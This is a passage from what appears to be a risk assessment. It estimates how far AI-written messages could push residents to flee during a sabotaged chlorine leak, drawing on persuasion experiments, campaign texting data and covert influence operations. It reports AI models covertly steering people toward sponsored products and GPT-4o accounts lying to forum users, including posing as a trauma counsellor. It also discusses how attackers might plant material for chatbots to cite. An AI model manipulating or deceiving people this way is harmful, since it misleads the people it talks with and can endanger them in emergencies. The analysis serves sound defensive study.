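Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. In public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves in principle and to commit money, even though fewer of them strengthened their existing beliefs. American participants were more likely than British ones to donate to a policy cause. Because these comparisons pooled people who read cards with those who talked to an AI, they show that people in different countries act at different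 rates, but not whether AI persuades better in one country than in another. For the chlorine scenario, a baseline measured in Britain may therefore not apply in India.

### Intending to act and acting

Psychologists studied the gap between intention and action long before AI chatbots existed. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their behaviour, which means intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. That figure can overstate how much intentions influence behaviour, because people who intend to exercise next week are often those who exercised last week.

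The better test is to randomly assign people to treatments meant to change their intentions and see what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments of this kind. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, so the effect on behaviour was a little over half the effect on intentions. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, report that statistical simulations also suggest that changing intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour. However, McDermott notes that a later meta-analysis reached a contrasting result.

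An estimate also cannot use 0.36 divided by 0.66 as a conversion rate. That ratio averages over many behaviours and includes only experiments that changed intentions significantly. It also starts from changed intentions, whereas opinion experiments stop a step earlier than the studies that Webb and Sheeran combined. Someone may come to believe that the gas is dangerous and still intend to stay, because an elderly parent cannot travel or because they heard on the radio that they should stay in.

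### From trials to the field

Effects often shrink between academic trials and real programmes. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studied nudges, which are small changes to how people receive information or face a choice. It covered 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, including every trial by two large teams that design nudges for government in the United States. These nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals.

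This gap does not justify dividing the petition effects by six, because DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of it. Small trials produce erratic results, and journals tend to print the impressive ones. Removing that 70% would lower the academic average to about 3.6 points. Differences between the nudges themselves account for most of the remaining gap, which leaves very little for the move from research to practice to explain. The petition studies were large, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance, so selective publication should affect these studies much less. Their weakness is that they paid people to hold the conversation.

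*Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) offers a closer parallel, because it tested the same messages on intentions and on actions. In an online experiment with 1,774 Americans, adding facts about a new COVID-19 booster to a simple message, or praising people for their earlier vaccinations, raised intention to get the booster by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers also texted the same messages to more than 100,000 patients of a Californian health system and checked vaccination records four weeks later. Compared with the simple text, the additions changed uptake by between −0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, and none of these differences was significant.

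The text reminders did help. Among patients who received none, 12.4% had the booster within four weeks, and reminders raised this by 1.13 percentage points on average. The most effective reminder used the phrase "claim your dose" and linked to a specific pharmacy chain, raising uptake by 1.93 points. Expert intuition predicted the results no better than the online experiment did. When Saccardo and colleagues asked 40 people at behavioural science conferences to choose the best of three messages, 60% picked one that offered a booster and a flu shot together. That message was the only one of the 14 that did not significantly increase uptake compared with no text.

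Most of these patients had heard about COVID-19 vaccines for nearly two years, so they had little left to learn from the added arguments. Residents who hear of a chlorine leak for the first time might respond more strongly to new claims. But the trial supports the pattern in the petition studies, where arguments that improved people's opinions did not produce more action than plainer appeals.

### Converting an opinion shift into people who act

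Suppose again that residents drive away once their rating of the danger passes a cut-off, this time 70 out of 100. The ratings follow the same bell curve as before, with a standard deviation of 20, and an AI-made message raises every rating by five points. The share who leave is the follow-through rate, meaning the share of a population that acts as a message intends. If the average rating starts at 50, this rate rises from 15.9% to 22.7%, an increase of 6.8 percentage points. If the average starts at 20, the rate rises from 0.6% to 1.2%, an increase of 0.6 points. In a district of 10,000 people, the same five-point change in opinion therefore adds about 680 departures in the first case and 60 in the second.

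| Average danger rating before and after | Share who leave before and after | Increase in percentage points | Increase per point of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 25 | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 50 → 55 | 15.9% → 22.7% | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 70 → 75 | 50.0% → 59.9% | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 90 → 95 | 84.1% → 89.4% | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The last column varies by a factor of more than ten, depending on how many people are close to the cut-off when the message arrives, so there is no constant conversion rate. More people would leave a frightened city than a calm one, unless most of those who could be persuaded to go had already gone. The increase also depends on the spread of ratings. With a standard deviation of 10 and a starting average of 50, it would be 4.4 points rather than 6.8.

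Even this calculation is incomplete, because conversations can increase action by more than the average change in opinion would suggest. In the second study, the conversations raised average support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations. If everyone's support had risen by that amount, and people signed whenever their support passed a fixed level, signing could have increased by about six percentage points at most, but it increased by 19.7. Perhaps a minority of participants changed their minds a great deal, or perhaps the conversations lowered the level of support at which people were willing to sign, as helping someone to make a plan might do.

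In the chlorine example, lowering the cut-off from 70 to 65 has the same effect on departures as raising every rating by five points. A survey that asked residents how dangerous they thought the gas was would detect only the change in ratings. Anyone using opinion data to estimate behaviour therefore also needs to know where the cut-off lies, how many people are just below it, and whether the message moves it, and experiments that measure only attitudes don't provide this information.

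### Whether cheap actions predict costly ones

Measuring behaviour directly avoids having to infer actions from changed opinions, but the behaviours in these experiments demanded little of participants. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe theirs as relatively undemanding and leave open whether the effects would extend to behaviour with higher stakes.

In the cut-off model, a more demanding action has a higher cut-off. With an average rating of 50 and the same five-point shift, the share of people who act rises by 9.3 percentage points if the cut-off is 60, by 6.8 if it is 70, and by only 1.7 if it is 90. A forecaster who measured the increase for the least demanding of these actions and assumed the same increase for the most demanding would be too high by a factor of more than five.

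Some of the evidence fits this picture. In the first petition study, people readily signed and left the charity's money where it was, but they gave little more of their own money and kept clicking for hardly any longer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar contrast among 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a free book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% when an AI model tried to steer them towards one.

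Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the search page and the AI conversations. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone gave up the book. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the AI had created real interest, since the people it steered did not give up their books more readily than anyone else. That is a fair reading, and the models had no instruction to make people refuse the dollar. But although the AI had steered a free choice by nearly 39 percentage points, it did not make people any more willing to give up a dollar for the book they had chosen.

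In other studies, AI was not always less persuasive when the action demanded more. In the DeepMind finance study, AI got more people to stake a bonus, which put money at risk, but not to ask for an adviser's time. Claude's success with donations to Save the Children also shows that a conversation can get people to give money when the model can explain what the money will do. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) found that a chatbot raised vaccination more than a one-way reminder did, and getting vaccinated takes more effort than signing a web page. People weigh what an action demands against what they expect to gain from it. Someone who flees a gas cloud gives up an evening and perhaps sits in a traffic jam but expects to escape poisoning, while someone who signs a petition gains almost nothing personally. The petition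 effect could therefore be too high or too low for the chlorine leak, so it is not a safe upper limit.

An estimate that has to start from the petition results should at least adjust for the baseline. Suppose that 20% of the control group signed and that AI raised this to 32.8%, the same increase as in the first study. In the cut-off model, that is a push of about 0.4 standard deviations towards acting. The same push would add about 3 percentage points to an action that 2% of people would have taken anyway, and about 15 to one that 30% would have taken, which is near the lower end of the departure rates after past chemical leaks. Both figures assume that a message about chlorine pushes people to leave as strongly as a seven-minute conversation pushed paid volunteers to sign, and none of these experiments tested that.

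## How many people the messages reach during a crisis

A message can only make people more likely to leave if they receive it and take notice. This was hardly a problem in the persuasion experiments, because the researchers paid participants to read and reply. The attacker in the chlorine scenario has to find an audience, and may have less than an hour to do so.

### Reach multiplied by effect

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: people receive a message, then accept or reject it. Most AI experiments measure only the second step. A message's total effect is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. If a message reaches 5% of the city and makes those people 20 percentage points more likely to leave, departures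 across the city rise by one point. A message that adds only two points has the same total effect if it reaches 50%.

Ben Tappin, who co-wrote the 2025 study of 19 language models, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that reach usually matters more than persuasiveness in practice because it varies far more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Consistent with this, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction in the laboratory had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, about 2.6 times that of a plain 200-word text. OpenAI (2025) reported on a covert propaganda operation, "Stop News", whose most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views and whose least popular had 87, a ratio of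 more than 700. Those are extremes from a single channel, but they differ far more than the laboratory effects did.

Tappin's argument has a limit in a single city, because reach can't exceed 100%. If a fake official alert already reaches 80% of residents, wider distribution can increase its effect by a quarter at most, and the wording starts to matter more.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated the impact of 13,206 vaccine-related links by multiplying each link's predicted effect on intentions to get vaccinated by the number of people who had seen it. To predict these effects, they ran experiments with 18,725 people and used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the results to links they had not tested.

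Each view of a post that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more to discourage vaccination than a view of unflagged content that encouraged scepticism. But according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, the unflagged content had 46 times the total impact of the flagged posts. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary of the research, notes that more than 50 million people saw one *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. That article had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined.

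The same method could work for messages about a gas leak if researchers had view counts and tested a sample of the messages in an experiment. They would still have to assume that a post persuades someone scrolling past as much as a participant who was asked to read it, and they would still be estimating changes in intentions rather than actions.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues also tried to find an audience for a persuasive chatbot outside the laboratory. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video had each raised support for a policy on university fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about five points a month later. They then spent $199.74 on Meta adverts inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including five cents of computing. If five in every hundred conversations produce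 a lasting convert, that is about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

Chen and colleagues estimated that conventional video adverts on YouTube cost $100 per persuaded voter. Their comparison with the chatbot depends heavily on the assumption that the video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about the video. The highest was 60% and the median was 14%. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's real-world effect, partly because the people they recruited through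 Prolific engaged with it more than those they recruited through Meta.

Cost is unlikely to stop someone with the means to sabotage a chemical plant. Even at $74 each, persuading 600 people would cost $44,400. A bigger obstacle is that few people want to talk to a strange chatbot. The advert that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations (0.9%) in which the person wrote at least two statements. If everyone in a city of 100,000 saw such an advert, about 880 would have a conversation that long. If each conversation had the largest effect from the petition experiments, 19.7 percentage points, about 170 more people would leave. A one-way text that reached 20% of the city and raised departures among recipients by one percentage point would lead 200 more people to leave.

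### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Many US midterm campaigns in 2026 used AI to hold text conversations with voters, which tested the first step on a much larger scale. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

In one of the largest efforts, a group supporting a liberal candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court texted voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) gives the group's figures. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign's response rate from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The trade publication CMOtech reports figures from companies that sell AI texting for fundraising.

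| Source of the figures | Texts or recipients | Response | Further engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin campaign group | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replied (about 0.9%) | Not given |
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | Not given | 1.7% replied | 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more |
| Vector Political, a texting firm, in NPR | 2.5 million texts | 5–10% of people reply, and the firm had 20,000–30,000 conversations | 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts |
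| Fundraising companies, in CMOtech | Nearly 71,000 texts | 2% | 115 donations |

All these figures come from campaigns or from firms with a product to sell, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. Vector Political's 20,000 to 30,000 conversations amount to only about one for every hundred texts sent. That could be consistent with a reply rate of 5% to 10% if each voter received several texts.

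According to figures Tadepalli cites, between 0.17% and 0.34% of the voters contacted had a long conversation. At those rates, contacting everyone in a city of 100,000 would lead to long conversations with 170 to 340 people. Conversations have the largest effects in the laboratory, but these rates suggest that an attacker could rarely use them on strangers. The rates are a poor guide to the reach of a one-way alert, because someone can read "gas is entering your home, leave now" and act on it without replying, and a count of replies would miss that person.

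### The audiences of covert campaigns

Hostile states have also tried AI-assisted persuasion, usually with little success. OpenAI rates the operations it uncovers on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above two. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

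Two years later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two campaigns that probably originated in China. Neither appeared to attract much genuine engagement. OpenAI put the one about technology and tariffs in Category One, which covers activity on a single platform with no evidence of wider spread. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed an operation built around a fake research institute at the lower end of Category Three. The operation's social media posts typically had few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

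Even an audience of that size would be of little use in a local emergency. One of the channels published in German. If it had 20,000 followers spread evenly across Germany's population of roughly 84 million, a city of 100,000 would contain about 24 of them. An attacker who wanted to affect a particular city would need local phone numbers, local groups or adverts targeted at that city.

The main exception came in October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first the company had disrupted at that level. The operators said news outlets had picked up their false stories.

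AI probably contributed little to that reach. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they did use it to make fake leaked documents, but local employees wrote much of what their front organisation published, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. Both operations reached people through existing news outlets, and arranging that takes longer than a gas cloud takes to disperse. But saboteurs choose when to attack, so they could spend the preceding months building a following in the city.

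OpenAI's reports also cover only operations that used its models and that it detected. A campaign that ran an open model on its own computers, or that hid more carefully, would not appear in them.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

Tadepalli concludes from this record that success in experiments has not translated into persuasion in the real world. Participants in a study volunteer their attention, but a canvasser has to keep a stranger from closing the door. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) agrees that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. Tappin's essay gives the more general reason to think that reach matters most.

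In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also judges AI to be much less persuasive in the real world than in the laboratory. Linch's best guess is that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention, lies between that of a median human and a median professional. But Linch warns that experiments may not show everything the models can do, and that research lags behind the newest systems.

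Linch gives the example of a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and those accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. A research ethics board would not normally allow such deception, but an attacker would not need its approval.

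The two percentiles measure different things, since one reflects raters' opinions of an argument and the other counts people who changed their minds. Users of that forum also ask strangers to argue with them, which matters more for reach. The Zurich result is evidence that AI can be more persuasive than laboratory tests suggest once people are listening, which is compatible with Tadepalli's claim that few people listen. Linch disagrees with the others mostly about how much persuasive ability remains untapped, but for an emergency it matters more whether people would still ignore the messages.

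### What elections can reveal about emergencies

Tadepalli also uses the midterm results as evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the adverts had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons, the final polls would already have reflected any voters the adverts had won over by then, and the other side was advertising too. The candidate the AI texts promoted in Wisconsin won easily, but it would be just as wrong to credit the texts for that.

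An effect too small to detect in an election could also matter in an emergency. In the earlier example of a city of 100,000, the messages would put 600 more people, or 0.6% of the population, on the road before any neighbours followed. Nobody could find a shift of that size in polls that were wrong by four points. The midterms are therefore evidence against an overwhelming effect from AI persuasion, but they cannot rule out one this small.

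A crisis also changes how messages compete for attention. A voter in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes received five political texts a day and had no idea who sent them, but a resident who can smell chlorine has a strong reason to read a text about it.

Elections are easier for the sender in other ways, because campaigns have months to work, lists of voters' phone numbers and the chance to try again when a message fails. An attacker would have to prepare everything without knowing exactly how the leak would develop. The low response rates in 2026 probably understate how many residents would read a message, but they may be about right for how many would hold a long conversation with a stranger while deciding whether to flee.

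### How a crisis changes reach

In the Graniteville survey, more than half of respondents believed they had received a message to evacuate, although no order covered them. Some may have misremembered, or cited a message afterwards to explain why they left. Still, the figure suggests that an emergency message can reach a large share of the people outside its intended audience.

An attacker could also take over a channel that people already watch, as the emergencies ministry suggested had happened with the false Volgograd notices. A hacked alert system gets people's attention without any help from AI. To find out what AI added, an assessor would have to compare an AI-written alert with a human-written one sent through the same system.

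Messages can also reach residents through chatbots, where the resident starts the conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes American voters who use chatbots as neutral researchers, including one who asked Claude about the Los Angeles mayoral race and received a recommendation. A resident might likewise ask a chatbot whether to stay or leave.

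The attacker could try to influence a chatbot's answer but would not control it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that advised political campaigns to publish clearer material on particular issues so that chatbots would draw on it. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips. The attacker could post fake footage of gas entering houses and hope that chatbots cite it, but a chatbot would have to find the footage and treat it as credible within the hour.

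A chatbot could also give bad advice without any interference, such as by applying the evacuation order for the streets beside the plant to the whole city, and the resulting harm would belong in H₀. To estimate the attacker's effect through chatbots, an assessor would need to know how many residents ask a chatbot in the first hour, how often the answer is wrong, and how much more often it is wrong after the attacker has planted material. Figures on how voters use chatbots in an election, when they have weeks to decide, don't provide any of these numbers.

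Other features of a crisis reduce reach or make it less predictable. An attack that cuts power or overloads the mobile network blocks hostile messages as well as official ones. The attacker gains from the network failure if the false warning arrives before it and the correction would have come afterwards, but loses if the official alert gets through first. People may also trust a warning more when it is forwarded by a relative than when it comes from an unknown number, but an estimate must count each forwarded copy towards either reach or the social multiplier, not both.

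Time limits reach even when everything works. Suppose that 60% of residents would eventually open a text, that half of those do so within 30 minutes, and that half of the remaining readers open it in each further 30 minutes. Then:

reach after t minutes = 0.60 × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

Under these invented assumptions, the message reaches about 7% of people after five minutes, 22% after 20 minutes and 45% after an hour. If it raises departures by three percentage points among its readers, a city of 100,000 has about 200 extra departures among people reached within five minutes and 1,350 among those reached within an hour. Few of the late departures would matter if the cloud had already gone.

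### What an assessor would need to know

The number of messages sent is a poor guide to how many residents read one in time. If a text campaign, a local Facebook group and a series of adverts each reach 10% of the city, together they could reach from 10% to 30%, depending on how much their audiences overlap. If each channel reached residents independently, the total would be about 27%. The 1988 paper on social amplification suggests that someone who sees the same claim in all three places may find it more convincing. A high overlap therefore lowers reach but could raise the effect on each person reached.

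| Quantity | Data that would measure it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Audience overlap | Which channels each resident saw, rather than totals for each channel | Each platform and phone company holds only its own records |
| Time to reach | When people opened the message, set against when they decided what to do | Phones may log the first time, but only a survey can recover the second |
| Repeat exposure | How often each person saw the claim, and from how many apparent sources | Spoken warnings and private chats leave few usable records |
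| Ability to act | Whether readers were in the affected area, awake, still at home and able to travel | View counts rarely include such details |

A forecaster also has to match the measure of reach to the measure of effect. In the Californian vaccination trial, text reminders raised uptake by 1.13 percentage points among everyone the researchers texted, including people who never opened the message. If only half the patients read it and the rest were unaffected, the effect among readers was 2.26 points. A forecaster should therefore multiply 1.13 by the share of residents the attacker texts, or 2.26 by the share who read the text. Multiplying 1.13 by the share who read it would deduct the non-readers twice and halve the estimate.

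## How fear, uncertainty and time pressure change the response

Unlike participants in the persuasion experiments, residents near a chlorine leak may be frightened, unsure what is happening and short of time. A forecaster can allow for these differences with a crisis adjustment factor:

crisis adjustment factor = change in action per person reached in the crisis / change in action per person in the experiment

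If a message raised an action by ten percentage points in an experiment and would raise departures by five points during the leak, the factor for converting the experimental effect into the crisis effect is 0.5. The factor could be above or below 1. Fear, uncertainty and haste may make people easier to manipulate, but they can also make people respond more strongly to official advice, or leave a hostile message with little additional effect.

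### Fear

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined data from 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, in experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that warn of harm to people who ignore their advice. On average, frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations further towards the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour than less frightening material did (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). The researchers found no condition in which frightening messages backfired.

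Frightening messages had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-off action, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended something people had to keep doing (0.43 compared with 0.21). The effect was also 0.43 when the message assured people that the action would work or that they were capable of it, and 0.21 when it did not. Both findings would favour an attacker's message such as "Drive away now and you will be safe", which recommends a single action and promises that it will work. They would also favour the official advice, because shutting the windows takes a minute and a fire officer can explain why it helps to keep the gas out.

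Making a message more frightening does not always make it more persuasive. In 21 samples that compared high with moderate fear, the difference in effect was −0.05 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so a modest difference in either direction is possible. Still, if sirens and a smell of gas have already alarmed a resident, a terrifying text may add little.

That last step is an inference, because the experiments varied how frightening the message was, not how frightened people were before they read it. Tannenbaum and colleagues draw this distinction, and only 71 of the 248 samples included any measure of fear. To isolate the effect of a frightening situation, an experimenter would have to frighten some participants but not others before giving them all the same message.

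There is less evidence on what frightened people do than on what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argued that knowing someone is afraid is not enough to predict whether they will, for example, sell shares, check the forecast or run away. Fear rarely leads to mass panic, and people in emergencies tend to form and follow crowds calmly, according to *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020).

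Checking the forecast may be the most relevant of those three reactions here, because it is a search for information. The vaccination review found that fear appeals encouraged people to look for information, and in a leak the result would depend on where they looked and whom they trusted. A resident who turns on the radio and trusts the fire service may well follow its advice to stay in, while someone who distrusts officials may search for other accounts and find the attacker's. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected frightening messages to work better from a respected public institution or a close friend than from a company, but most of the experiments gave too little detail about the source to test this. An attacker who impersonates the fire service would benefit from people's trust in it until the real service contradicted the message.

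Fear could therefore raise the factor for people who are not yet alarmed, especially if the message gives them something simple to do. For people who are already alarmed and have a trusted source telling them to stay in, the factor could easily be below 1.

### Uncertainty

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person would revise a belief given new evidence. Suppose two residents initially estimate that gas has reached a dangerous level in 20% of the houses on their street. The first is guessing, and is only as confident as if the estimate came from reports on five houses, one of them with dangerous gas levels. The second used to work at the plant, and is as confident as if it came from reports on 100 houses, 20 of them with dangerous levels.

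Each then receives five messages that seem to come from different neighbours, all reporting dangerous gas indoors. If the residents take every report at face value, the new estimate is:

(earlier reports of gas + new reports of gas) / (all earlier reports + all new reports)

The five messages raise the guesser's estimate by 40 percentage points, to (1 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 60%. The same messages raise the former worker's estimate by about four points, to (20 + 5) / (100 + 5), or about 24%.

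Most people near a chemical plant know about as much as the guesser, so their uncertainty should make a message more effective than experiments on familiar subjects suggest. That would fit the earlier contrast between presidential candidates and conspiracy theories, although the experiments on those two subjects also differed in other ways.

Officials can move a loosely held belief just as easily. Suppose the fire service announces that it has tested the air indoors, and the guesser gives this as much weight as reports of 40 houses without dangerous gas. The guesser's estimate would then be 1/45, or about 2%, without the hostile messages and 6/50, or 12%, with them, so the messages add ten percentage points rather than 40. If the guesser also suspects that all five messages have the same author and counts them as one report, the estimate is 2/46, or about 4%, and the messages add about two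 points.

In this example, the effect on belief varies by a factor of about 20 for the same person and the same five messages. The effect on action could vary even more. If the guesser would leave once the estimate passed 30%, the messages on their own would be enough to make the guesser leave, but they would not be enough after the fire service's announcement.

Residents can also judge the message by what they see and smell. Clear air and calm neighbours would count against it, but a faint smell of chlorine in the kitchen might seem to confirm it, even at a concentration too low to do much harm. Some attacks give people very little to observe. If hackers corrupt a bank's records, for example, customers can't check a rumour that their savings have gone by looking around them, so they would depend more on what others tell them.

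Real people do not update this neatly, and nobody can directly measure how many reports a resident's belief is worth. Survey researchers could still ask people for their estimate, how sure they are of it, and how much they would trust an announcement from the fire service. Experiments that record only a single rating of belief measure neither that certainty nor that trust.

### Time pressure

A deadline could make people more gullible, so that they accept more of everything they read. Or it could make them less accurate, so that they accept more false claims but also reject more true ones. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested which of these happens in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They showed 760 American adults 32 news headlines, half true and half false, and asked whether each was accurate. About half the participants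 had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no time limit. Everyone earned 5p for each correct answer.

Participants with a deadline judged 69.6% of the headlines correctly, compared with 72.7% for participants without one. Accuracy fell for both true and false headlines, and the researchers found no credible shift towards believing headlines in general. Both groups were more inclined to call a headline false than true.

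A fall of three percentage points in accuracy can represent a larger relative change in how many people believe a false claim. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical participant would accept an unfamiliar false headline about 13% of the time without a deadline and 18% with one, an increase of roughly a third. Acceptance of an unfamiliar true headline would fall from about 63% to 60%. In the chlorine leak, haste would make the false alarm somewhat more believable and the genuine advice to stay indoors somewhat less believable, and both changes would push residents towards leaving.

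The increase of a third does not carry over directly. Participants knew they were judging accuracy, and a far higher proportion of the headlines were false than most people usually see. Residents who are not expecting fake alerts would probably believe more than 13% of them to begin with, which leaves less room for a relative increase. The deadline was also mild, since people in a pilot with no time limit took a median of 6.9 seconds. Someone deciding whether to drive through a gas cloud has more time but also more to work out, such as where the children are and which way the wind is blowing.

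Sultan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants had seven seconds to judge each headline while doing another mental task, and could then revise their answers at leisure. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because participants believed fewer false headlines. This fits the view in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* that deliberation usually helps people recognise misinformation. An emergency with a short deadline removes much of the opportunity to deliberate.

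Familiarity had a far larger effect than the deadline. Participants were much more likely to accept a headline they said they had seen before, and time pressure weakened this tendency only slightly. People might therefore be readier to believe a sudden warning if saboteurs had spent months spreading rumours about safety at the plant. The experiment did not test this directly, because the researchers asked participants whether headlines were familiar rather than showing them the same headlines repeatedly.

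Time pressure probably makes a conversation with an AI model less persuasive. The models' advantage over debaters seemed to come from the number of claims they made, and a resident with five minutes would hear only a few. Time pressure could therefore raise the factor for a short false alert but lower it for a long persuasive dialogue, the format used in most of the experiments.

### Following a faulty robot in a simulated fire

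*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) came closer to combining fear, uncertainty and time pressure. Each participant first watched a robot behave well or badly during an ordinary task. The researchers then set off fire alarms and filled the area with artificial smoke, and the participant had to decide whether to follow the robot's directions.

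Everyone in the fire emergency followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. According to CBS News, people in simulations without an emergency had been less willing to trust a faulty robot, and the researchers thought that participants in the fire saw it as an authority. Some people stopped following the robot only when it made further mistakes during the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that others still kept going, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

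The experiment has several weaknesses as a guide to the chlorine leak, although it looks like strong evidence that a crisis makes people more obedient to machines. Participants may have guessed they were in no danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. They were mostly young university students, who might trust technology more than other people do. To measure the effect of the emergency itself, the researchers would have needed to randomly assign people to face the same choice with or without the smoke and alarms.

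The robot was also standing in front of the participants, while a hostile text has to compete with the radio, the neighbours and many other messages on the phone. None of the AI persuasion experiments described earlier put participants in apparent danger, so this older study partly fills that gap.

It also shows why a forecaster has to specify which action the message is meant to change. The fire alarm had already given people a reason to leave, and the robot influenced the route they took. If most residents near the plant were already in their cars, a message saying "leave now" would change little, but one claiming that the northern road was closed could still send thousands the wrong way.

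### Doubts about Hurricane Irma

Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida on 10 September 2017, provides the best evidence from a real emergency. Five days earlier, Rush Limbaugh, then the most popular talk radio host in the United States, told listeners that official hurricane warnings served a political agenda on climate change. News outlets widely reported his remarks.

*Political Storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) used smartphone location data to see who left. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate*, the researchers worked out where each phone spent the night and used local 2016 election results to estimate how its owner had probably voted. They counted someone as an evacuee if the phone spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from home. Measuring what people did is a considerable advantage because few evacuation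 studies have compared what people expected to do with what they then did.

About 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap of 10 to 11 percentage points remained between people living within 150 metres of each other, who faced almost the same threat from the storm. It had not appeared in earlier hurricanes or in the two days before the broadcast, and it peaked at the same time as Google searches for Limbaugh and hurricanes.

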